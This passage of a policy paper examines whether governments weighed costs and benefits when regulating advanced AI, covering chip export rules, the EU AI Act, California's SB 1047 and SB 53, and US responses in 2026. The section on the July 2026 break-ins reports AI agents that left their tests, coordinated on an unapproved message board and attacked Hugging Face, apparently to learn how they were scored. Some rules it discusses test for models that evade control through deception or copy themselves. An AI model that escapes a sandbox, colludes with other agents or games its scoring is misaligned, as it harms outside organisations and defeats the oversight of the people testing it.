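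| Nuclear weapons | Not for the programme as a whole; sometimes between ways to provide deterrence | Military effect and price; little on later generations | People who wanted to disarm |
| Nuclear power | Yes for most safety measures beyond adequate protection; not below that level | Accident risk and the cost of safety; little on the benefits of reactors that nobody built | The owner, to get a licence; usually the regulator, to order a later improvement |
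| Pathogen research | Yes after the 2014 pause; the 2025 order didn't ask for a new assessment | Relative risk in numbers; benefits mostly in words | Researchers and the officials who funded them |

Officials weighed costs and benefits less when they faced a human enemy. Nuclear weapons are the most informative case because they are a technology, yet officials treated them much more like terrorism than like nuclear power. Whether there is an enemy seems to matter more than whether the danger comes from a technology. If that is right, officials are more likely to neglect the costs of an AI programme when they are worried about China than when they are worried about the AI itself.

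Another explanation is that reactor owners and university scientists were organised groups that knew exactly how the rules would burden them, and the law gave the owners a procedure for objecting. The burden of counter-terrorism was spread across taxpayers and airline passengers. AI companies are more like the reactor owners in this respect.

Counter-terrorism resembles AI regulation in that an AI agent, like a terrorist, can look for a way around a safeguard. But terrorists have attacked many times, so analysts can compare the damage from a typical attack with the cost of preventing it. That comparison is of little use for a danger such as advanced AI, whose worst case matters most and has never happened. Unlike AI, terrorism also has no benefits that a safety measure might delay.

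Mueller and Stewart report that regulators in several countries generally consider a yearly risk of death unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, and acceptable if it is below about 1 in a million. The yearly risk of death from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2012, including the attacks of 2001, was 1 in 4 million. Even the lowest forecast of extinction from AI in the earlier table, 1 in 31,200, is above 1 in 100,000. By the standard that makes much counter-terrorism spending look excessive, AI would deserve serious attention. However, the AI figures are people's opinions, while the terrorism figure is based on a count of deaths.

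The early arguments over the atomic bomb resemble those over AI, with scientists asking for international control while governments worried about rivals. But governments built the bomb in secret and no company sold it to the public, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI and would notice if they lost it.

Of these cases, nuclear power comes closest to the relationship between an AI regulator and private companies whose product is useful but potentially disastrous. A government could copy the two-level rule by requiring AI developers to meet a basic safety standard whatever the cost, and weighing the costs of further measures against their benefits. The standard would be hard to set because engineers can estimate how a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do this reliably for an AI system more capable than any that exists.

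Of the four cases, pathogen research poses the danger most like that of advanced AI, since a small group of experts creates something that could spread worldwide, partly to learn how to defend against it. The 2014 pause also shows that a government can stop research first and weigh its costs and benefits afterwards. The pause was easy to carry out, however, because the government funded the research and could withhold the money. Private investors fund most frontier AI, and they would lose a great deal during a three-year pause.

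These four cases are famous and well documented rather than randomly chosen, and all the regulatory decisions among them are American. The pattern might disappear in a wider sample that included other countries, or dangers that people considered securitising and then forgot. Encryption is one case that doesn't fit. For decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, because foreign enemies could use it to hide their messages. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. After years of pressure from software companies and privacy campaigners, the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, even though the foreign threat remained.

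## Whether rules on advanced AI were tested for costs and benefits

A government may publish a rule on advanced AI without a cost-benefit analysis because its officials thought the danger too serious to measure in money, because the procedure they followed did not require an analysis, or because they lacked the data for one. The documents behind the rule help to distinguish these explanations, since agencies usually record which legal requirements applied and how they met them.

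### What US law exempts from analysis

Four requirements matter for US agencies, and each treats security differently.

| Requirement | What an agency must do | Exception for security | Exports of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | Assess the costs and benefits of significant rules | Military and foreign affairs functions, except procurement and trade in non-defence goods and services | The order applies |
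| Administrative Procedure Act (1946) | Publish a proposal and take comments | Military and foreign affairs functions | Exempt under a separate export law |
| Regulatory Flexibility Act (1980) | Analyse the effect on small businesses | None of its own | Exempt, because no proposal is required |
| Executive Order 14192 (2025) | Remove ten rules for each new one and offset its cost | Military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions | Exempt if officials treat the rule as a security measure |

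Only the 1993 order directly requires agencies to weigh costs against benefits. Under its current text, in *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews rules. Agencies must send OMB an assessment of the potential costs and benefits of any significant rule. For the largest rules, they must also supply the underlying analysis, with numbers where feasible, and compare alternatives. The threshold for this fuller analysis is an annual effect of $100 million, though it was $200 million from April 2023 to January 2025.

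The order's security exclusion does not cover the import or export of non-defence goods and services. The Commerce Department controls an AI chip that a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy as a civilian product with possible military uses. A rule that restricts the chip's export therefore still needs an assessment of costs and benefits, although nobody can sue an agency for ignoring the order.

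The exemption from public comment is broader. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice and comment and from most of its provisions on judicial review. An exporter who thinks officials overlooked a cost is therefore unlikely to get a judge to order a better analysis, whereas a court ruling did push the Department of Homeland Security to publish its figures on airport scanners. The exemption also removes the duty to study effects on small businesses, because the Regulatory Flexibility Act covers only rules for which an agency has to publish a proposal, as the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* shows.

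In March 2025 the State Department tried to widen the foreign affairs exemption. Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined in a notice that every federal effort to control "the transfer of goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders is a foreign affairs function (State Department, 2025). He reasoned that his main duty was to protect Americans from foreign threats, which could include flows of drugs, weapons and technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Regulations Exempt from Notice and Comment, State Department Declares* points out that the law normally requires at least 30 days' public notice of a proposed rule.

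This is close to what Wæver feared, that an official could place a whole field under security by declaring that it belongs there. But Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, expect the courts to reject the attempt. The courts have given agencies little clear guidance, and Migala (2024), in a law review article on the exemption's history, calls the case law confused. Some judges have asked whether public comment would provoke clearly undesirable international consequences, which is hard to show for an ordinary trade rule. Agencies had been claiming the exemption more often even before the notice appeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice*.

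The notice changes little for AI chips, since the 2018 law already exempts them. It could matter for a rule on foreigners' use of American cloud services if an agency issued that rule under another law. It would not cover a requirement to test models inside the United States. Rubio cited only the Administrative Procedure Act, so the duty to assess costs and benefits under the 1993 order stands.

### The AI diffusion rule

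The Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule on advanced AI a week before it left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also put the first controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief can copy.

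The bureau then made large exceptions. Companies in 18 places that it considered low-risk, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy freely if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under an arms embargo stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country got an allocation for 2025 to 2027, which it could double by reaching an agreement with Washington. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025) puts the basic allocation at 50,000 chips. The bureau didn't treat small orders, up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer at the same rate of conversion, as a danger and required no licence for them.

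#### What officials weighed in words

The bureau gave a subsection to risks and benefits. The risks were that AI could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, support powerful cyberattacks, improve rival armies and enable mass surveillance. The benefits included faster drug development, better climate models and personal tutors. Officials wrote that the world could fully enjoy these benefits only if trustworthy companies abroad could buy large quantities of chips.

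The benefits also affected what the rule required. The bureau left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". Small research groups could use them to study safety, for example, and small firms had built translation software on them. The bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks and to reconsider if they grew. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, to reduce the burden on developers, since a spy would have no reason to steal such a model. For open models, at least, the bureau seems to have weighed the benefits instead of only citing them.

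One stated advantage of the rule was that it would give officials time to learn about the dangers of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the strongest spread around the world. Acemoglu and Lensman formalised this argument for gradual adoption, but the bureau did not estimate how much anyone would learn from a delay or what it would cost.

#### What officials counted

The rule's figures cover only paperwork. The bureau expected companies to file 800 more submissions a year and thought these would fit within its existing estimates. The slowest type of form takes an hour and a half on average, so the added submissions would take at most 1,200 hours a year, which would cost $180,000 at $150 an hour.

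The chips themselves are worth far more. If each chip costs $30,000, a single country's allocation is worth $1.5 billion. At that price, a rule that blocked sales of about 6,700 chips a year would have reduced revenue by $200 million, the threshold for a full analysis at the time. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that many in the US technology industry had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm American companies.

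Lost revenue is not the same as economic loss, however. While chips are scarce, a manufacturer that cannot sell to one country can sell to another, and the main loss falls on the buyer who goes without. The cost to the United States would be greater if foreign customers turned to Chinese chips and stayed with them. A proper estimate would have had to account for how scarce chips would be and how fast Chinese manufacturers would catch up. Both are uncertain, but companies and investors regularly forecast them.

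Officials did not claim that the rule was exempt from the 1993 order. They cited its instruction to assess all costs and benefits, acknowledged that the rule was "significant", and then moved on to paperwork requirements. They may have sent OMB an assessment that the public never saw. The order requires agencies to release such material after they publish a rule, but the Federal Register's record for this one lists no supporting documents (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The bureau claimed an exemption only from advance notice and from the study of effects on small businesses. It still invited comments for four months before companies had to comply, and received 67.

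#### The withdrawal

In May 2025, three days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries outside the favoured group. These claims may well be right, but the department offered no estimate of the costs or of the security that the country would give up by rescinding the rule.

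The bureau planned in its regulatory agenda to rescind parts of the rule and issue a more streamlined one. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a final version reached OMB for review in late February 2026. By then, officials had gone more than nine months without enforcing the old rule or finishing the new one.

The security exemption made it easy to impose the rule without a published estimate and just as easy to drop it. The prediction that governments weigh costs and benefits less when they face a threat is usually used to argue that they regulate too cautiously, but here a decision to allow more chip exports received just as little scrutiny.

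### The 2024 proposal on reporting

Four months before the diffusion rule, the same bureau proposed that developers of the most powerful models report on them to the government. Its notice in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), covered anyone in the United States who planned a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations or owned a sufficiently large computing cluster. They would have to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days, including questions about safety tests and the protection of model weights.

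The bureau acted under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents collect information to make sure industry can support national defence. It therefore had to describe the benefits as benefits to national defence. Officials argued that arms manufacturers would need reliable models, so the government had to know which companies were building them, whether the models behaved predictably and whether a hostile state could sabotage them. The government might also have to "stimulate development" if there were too few models.

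The proposal also addresses some of the concerns usually associated with extinction. Its definition of a covered model includes one that could evade human control through deception, and companies would have to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. Officials treated these dangers as matters for the defence industry because the law they relied on was about defence. The notice's legal justification suggests that the United States was worried about falling behind, even though the tests it lists point to a fear of losing control.

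The cost estimate is more informative than the one for the diffusion rule. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which would cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. It thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time.

Officials put no value on the benefits, but the break-even point is simple to calculate. At $13.7 million for each death prevented, the reports' benefits would equal their cost if they prevented one death every 18 years. If the only benefit were a lower chance of extinction, the reports would have to cut the yearly chance by about 1 in 6 billion, less than a hundred-thousandth of even the lowest forecast in the earlier table. A cost-benefit analysis would almost certainly have supported the proposal, unless the proposal had costs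 that the bureau left out.

The bureau itself called the information companies would report extremely sensitive, and a leak of a leading company's security arrangements could do more damage than the forms would cost to fill in. Companies also feared that reporting would lead to licensing. As for the benefits, a report reduces danger only if someone in government reads it and can act on it, and the notice did not explain what would happen if a company reported that its model could escape human control.

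When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security presented reporting as good for both innovation and security. It did not analyse the effect on small businesses because it expected only well-resourced technology companies to reach the thresholds. The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it depended on.

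His administration then began examining the cost of rules in general. In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which advises the president, asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. Companies burdened by a rule would have had an obvious reason to answer, but the people a rule protects often don't know it exists, so such an inquiry will tend to collect costs and miss benefits.

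### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes European Union (EU) laws, published an impact assessment with its draft AI Act in April 2021. At that stage the Act dealt mainly with "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or controls medical devices. The Commission had to revise the assessment after an internal board that checks the quality of such documents rejected the first version in December 2020.

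The assessment compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, and the Commission chose mandatory rules for high-risk uses only. It estimated that for a high-risk system costing €170,000, compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 per cent of the price in total. Organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the benefits, such as less discrimination and greater public trust, mostly in words.

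Critics could then challenge the figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, used the Commission's supporting study to claim that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the study replied that this estimate applied the highest costs to far too many companies, since most AI would not be high-risk and many firms already did some of what the Act required. The dispute showed which assumptions the total depended on, though it left the actual cost unsettled.

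#### Duties added during negotiation

The 2021 draft did not include the duties most closely tied to fears of catastrophe. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, negotiated rules for general-purpose models. Their agreement of December 2023 placed extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble mentions risks such as help with weapons, models that copy themselves and loss of human control.

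Neither Parliament nor the Council published an impact assessment of these duties, and the Commission did not extend its own to cover them. Under a 2016 agreement between the three institutions, Parliament and the Council are to assess the impact of substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary", so they can make a large change to a draft law without estimating what it will cost. The detailed requirements came later, in a code of practice, so an estimate in 2023 would have been difficult but not impossible.

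Officials costed the Act's duties about ordinary harms but not those about catastrophe, which were added late. This is weaker evidence for securitisation theory than it appears, because other late additions also went without a new assessment. Parliament, for instance, obtained a duty unrelated to extinction, which requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry that buys a targeting system therefore has no duties under the Act, but if a company sells the same system to hospitals, the Act covers that use. The American exclusions for national security work differently, because a chip exporter must still obey a security rule that nobody has fully assessed.

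#### The 2026 amendment

The EU reconsidered the Act's costs in a 2026 law that amended it. The Commission, which proposed the law in November 2025, argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and that complying without them would raise costs so much that the original deadline was no longer justified. It supplied a staff paper on the expected savings instead of a full impact assessment. The law postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

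The duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and their date did not change. Legislators therefore granted relief on grounds of cost only to the part of the Act that had received a cost estimate, which did not include the duties about catastrophe. This may be because legislators find catastrophe harder to trade off against money, or because the systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of very rich companies, while thousands of smaller ones were lobbying about the other duties. A full comparison would also set the savings against the protection lost during the delay, since a postponed rule against discriminatory software protects nobody until it applies.

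### State laws in California and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on infrastructure.

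The legislature's appropriations committees examined what the bill would cost the state government. They did not have to consider what it would cost developers, or whether patients might wait longer for a medicine. The bill's opening findings mentioned the benefits of AI, including advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, before the risks of weapons and cyberattacks.

Most arguments about benefits came from outside the official analysis. Researchers and investors warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open-weight models, because developers might be liable for what others did with them. Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain. Unlike the AI Act's critics, none of them had an official estimate to argue over.

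In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large one. He thought the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security" and hold back useful innovation. He did not dispute that a catastrophe was possible, and wrote that the state should not wait for one before acting, but he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems behave.

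Newsom weighed costs against benefits in deciding on the veto, but he did not publish an estimate either. He thought the bill would bring less safety and cost more than its supporters claimed. His argument about small models supports a broader law as much as it supports a veto. Talk of catastrophe convinced the legislature but did not stop him from considering what the public would lose.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not make developers liable for catastrophes as SB 1047 would have. During that year, a group of experts convened by Newsom had spent months on a report about frontier AI, which recommended transparency of this kind. The report reviewed evidence from other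 industries but did not estimate what the law would cost. The committees again looked at the state's own spending.

Illinois, whose legislature has a similar procedure, took up frontier AI in 2026 with SB 315. Estimates under the state's Fiscal Note Act cover public spending and revenue, so a bill can impose large costs on private companies or save many lives without either appearing in its fiscal note.

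All of these measures also limit costs by applying only to companies that can afford to comply. SB 53 sets its threshold by revenue, SB 1047 set its threshold by the cost of training, and the federal proposal and the AI Act set theirs by computing power. A threshold is a reasonable substitute for an estimate of compliance costs, since a form that takes an employee two months is a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions. But it doesn't measure what users lose if a rule delays a model that millions of them would use, and that loss is greater when the developer is large.

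### Separating the explanations

If fear of catastrophe explained the missing analyses, rules about ordinary harms from AI should have better analyses. The table also includes three rules that legislators or officials did not justify by the risk of an AI catastrophe. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing. California's privacy agency finished rules in 2025 on automated decisions, cyber security audits and the handling of personal data. The US Justice Department restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and other hostile states in January 2025, the same month as the diffusion rule.

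| Measure | Main concern | Who made it | Official estimate of private costs | Official estimate of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Rival states and weapons | Agency | Paperwork only | In words |
| Reporting proposal | National defence | Agency | 5,000 hours a year | In words |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Safety and rights | Commission draft | Yes, for each system | Mostly in words |
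| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Large-scale harm | Parliament and Council | None | None |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Catastrophe | Legislature | None | None |
| Colorado's AI law | Discrimination | Legislature | None | None |
| California's privacy rules | Privacy and automated decisions | Agency | About $3.5 billion in the first year, later about $1.2 billion | Partly, for avoided cybercrime |
| Justice Department's data rule | Hostile states | Agency | About $459 million a year | In words |

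Differences in lawmaking procedure explain more of the table than fear of AI does. Colorado's legislators were worried about biased hiring software rather than extinction, yet they had no more analysis of private costs than California's had for SB 1047. Governor Jared Polis said he was concerned about the Colorado law's effect on the industry when he signed it, and the state later postponed it. Legislatures in both states had estimates of what the bills would cost the government because their rules require them.

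California's privacy agency worked under a different rule during the same period. State agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment when they expect a regulation to have an effect of more than $50 million in a year. The privacy agency's estimate seems to have been useful. After companies and Newsom objected to the cost, the agency narrowed the rules, and its estimate of the first-year cost fell by about two-thirds. (Much of the original estimate was for cyber security audits rather than AI.) If an agency had written SB 53 as a regulation with effects of that size, the same duty would have applied, no matter how frightening the danger.

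Treating AI as a security matter is a smaller but real part of the explanation. It explains why the diffusion rule was issued without advance notice and why the bureau did not have to study the effects on small businesses. It does not explain why there was no dollar estimate, since the 1993 order applied. The Justice Department's rule also counts against a simple version of the theory. Its officials named hostile states and called the threat urgent, but still published a dollar figure for the cost. They did not put a value on the benefits, but argued that these were large enough to justify the cost.

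The two January 2025 rules may differ because of habit. The Commerce Department's export rules usually count only the paperwork, and officials rushing to finish before a change of president had little reason to try something new. This explanation fits the Paris School's idea of security as routine administration better than the idea of security as a state of emergency. Existential framing probably had little influence, because the department would have written the same short section for a control on machine tools.

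Lack of data is a good explanation for the table's missing estimates of benefits but a poor one for its missing estimates of costs. Hardly any of these measures has a monetary estimate of benefits, even those about discrimination, on which researchers have decades of evidence, so it is unsurprising that officials could not value a lower chance of catastrophe. However, the Commission estimated costs for high-risk systems before most of those systems existed, and the Commerce Department could predict the hours that 15 companies would spend on a new kind of report.

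Legislators could also have asked for a break-even figure. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fifty deaths come to $685 million at the official federal value of a life. At a cost to developers of $20 million a year, the law would break even by preventing one incident with 50 deaths every 34 years. The $20 million is a guess, but a legislative analyst could have made a better estimate by asking a few companies how many people they would have to hire.

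## How governments responded to the warnings of 2026

Governments wrote most of their rules on advanced AI while its worst dangers were still hypothetical. In July 2026 AI agents broke into real companies, and by September some of the people who build such agents were publicly warning of human extinction. If warnings like these change how governments weigh costs and benefits, what officials did next should show it. The United States is the main test case because most of the leading companies are based there.

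### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test was meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could hack, and it prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation", according to a company statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Nobody intended the agents to leave the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

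On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, the earliest in April. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of agents during their own tests, but much weaker evidence for the claim that dominated the news by September, that a later system could kill everyone.

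### Controls that came before the alarm

The Trump administration had begun to intervene before the July attack. In May the president called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version, which set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government. The journalists Sanger and Volz describe this process as a 30-day safety review full of loopholes, since it leaves out open-source models. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) attributes the government's growing involvement to concern about national security and to the arrival of frontier models.

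Officials soon went further than the order. In late June they asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, with the government approving each customer's access, as Stan reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). In July two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

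The administration also kept its method for vetting models secret from everyone except participating companies, as Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that the administration put export controls on one leading AI company with little or no justification. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate".

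The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that distrusts most regulation, and the CNBC report relies on unnamed sources. If both are right, however, the government restricted private companies' products without a public standard or a published account of the costs. That is closer to the exceptional measures of securitisation theory than anything officials did in response to the extinction warnings. No official document records the cost to a bank that had to wait for a model able to find flaws in its software. The restrictions came from fear of hackers and foreign states, so this was national securitisation.

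### Trump's China argument

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI might lead to human extinction. He said he was not, but that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't "win AI". He has repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. When Amodei's essay and the AI employees' letter raised the possibility of deliberately slowing development, Trump answered that China would take the lead.

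That answer is itself a securitising move, with Trump as the securitising actor, China as the threat, and America's position in the world as the referent object. Securitising actors normally ask for more power over the people they govern, but Trump asked the public to accept that the government would leave a dangerous industry largely alone.

Trump had serious reasons for his position. Chinese models are not far behind American ones, and China has an advantage in generating electricity, which AI uses in huge amounts. Jay Clayton, who now coordinates Trump's AI policy, argues that being first "will better enable us to address those risks", which is also Aschenbrenner's argument for a national lead. Trump thinks that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can catch people who misuse models, and that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. VOA's *US, China leaders agree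 on human control of military SI* reports that he considers the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching.

The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), by a scholar of international relations, argues that unregulated AI is the greater danger to American security. People in China, Russia and Iran have already used Anthropic's models for hacking and surveillance, and some have used them in ways that could support biological weapons development. Chinese companies also train their own models on the output of American ones (distillation). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis, so if the United States slows down, China does too.

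The comparison is persuasive as long as Chinese developers depend on American models, but nobody has shown how far they could get without them. The misuse is a weaker argument for slowing down because it involved models that companies had already released.

A government could compare the two dangers with the break-even method. Suppose a slowdown lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raised the chance of China overtaking the United States by 10 points. If the lives of all Americans are valued at $4.4 quadrillion, the reduction in extinction risk is worth $4.4 trillion. The slowdown would then be worthwhile unless losing the lead cost the country more than $44 trillion, which is well over a year's national output. If Sheehan is right and the chance of being overtaken rises by only 1 point, that threshold becomes $440 trillion. But if the slowdown lowered the chance of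 extinction by only 0.001 points and raised China's chance by 10, the threshold would fall to $440 billion, and Trump's policy would look sensible.

These inputs are invented, and people would dispute the real ones. Someone who says only that China would win has addressed none of them. When Sanger and Volz asked about the policy, the White House said it continued to balance innovation and security but gave no specifics.

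Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to consider the alternative of not regulating when they propose a significant rule, but an administration that proposes no rule does not have to produce an assessment. This would have been true even if Trump had never mentioned China, so the China argument did not necessarily spare the decision from scrutiny. There were also other reasons for inaction. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cyber security agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phone the president about policies they dislike, and that officials then change or drop them. Trump also sees AI as a driver of the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

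The administration's trade policy gives another reason for doubt. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A president who thought a Chinese lead endangered national survival would hardly offer China the means to achieve it. Officials could reply that Chinese firms would otherwise buy Chinese chips. Even so, the administration treated the rivalry with China as a decisive reason not to regulate AI, yet was willing to compromise on it in trade.

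After September 2001, Sanger and Volz recall, Vice-President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on even a remote chance that Pakistani scientists would help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. This position became known as the "1 percent doctrine". Hubinger's estimate for human extinction is at least ten times higher, yet it had little effect on the White House. This fits the earlier cases, in which officials gave less weight to costs when they faced a human enemy. Officials may also have found a specific fear about particular scientists easier to believe than a forecast about machines.

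### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House, and the companies signed a voluntary accord. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, to use independent auditors, and to have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it came without any means of enforcement, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

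Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". This is partly true, since customers will pay for reliable models, but any safety test that delays a useful product creates a conflict. Without a conflict there would be no trade-off to weigh, so denying it avoids a cost-benefit analysis as effectively as declaring an emergency does.

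After administration officials met the accord's signers on 3 December, the White House announced some deadlines. It said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies agreed only to "aim" for a board review by the January date.

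On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Trump used the term as praise, although people who fear extinction had long used almost the same word for the thing they feared.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head, Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The force's first stated task was to keep America in the lead. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to deal with foreign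 states, criminal groups and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Its stated targets are all people or organisations, so it is unclear whether its remit covers an AI agent that escaped without anyone's help.

According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton's force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. The White House has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks.

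Both groups will get little help from the government's testing centre in the Commerce Department. By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)). The centre's budget is $10 million a year. In 2026 the White House let AI development continue while officials wrote their reports, which left the burden of proof on those who wanted to slow it down. In 2014 it had paused funding for dangerous pathogen research while consultants weighed the risks and benefits.

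### Talks with the rival

The US administration cited China as a reason not to regulate AI, but it also agreed to discuss the technology's dangers with the Chinese government. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

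According to Bessent, when the two presidents met again in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement.

Neither country gives up much by joining the dialogue, whereas the 1946 plan to control atomic energy failed because each side would have had to accept a large risk first. The dialogue also shows that officials could see a shared danger even though China had been named as the threat. An incident channel would be useful if an AI agent built in one country attacked a power grid in the other, since the country attacked might otherwise mistake it for an act of war.

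### Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, three stronger or revised bills had been proposed, none of which would override stricter state laws. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which welcomes the bills.

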